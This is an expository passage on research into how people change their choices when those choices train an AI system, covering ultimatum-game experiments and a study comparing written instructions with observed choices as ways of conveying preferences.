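In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers analysed responses from 213 people, who each received 24 offers of between $1 and $6. About half knew that their answers would train an AI system they would encounter in a later session. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, but treated fair offers the same way.

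Rejecting an offer cost participants very little, though, because their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly selected round. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round counted, and less than a cent on average. The bonus in the later session would be 15%, which gave them a selfish reason to train the system to be generous.

A second experiment separated this motive from a concern for fairness. People still rejected more unfair offers when only others would encounter the system. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system what they wanted it to do. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change persisted after people learned that their answers were no longer used to train AI.

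It is debatable whether these people misreported. Someone who would normally accept $2 but rejects it to teach a system fairness misrepresents their usual behavior, but may accurately show how they want the system to behave, which is what a developer building an alignment target needs to know. To find out whether people also exaggerate to outvote others, researchers would have to give them conflicting goals and tell them how their answers would be combined.

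Even people with no reason to mislead an AI system can have trouble telling it what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written instructions for an AI system with choices they made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the instructions did, mostly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Many also misjudged which method was more accurate for them and picked the wrong one. This favours choices over written descriptions when people want a system to understand them, but the experiment did not compare choices with ratings, and nobody's answers had to compete with anyone else's.
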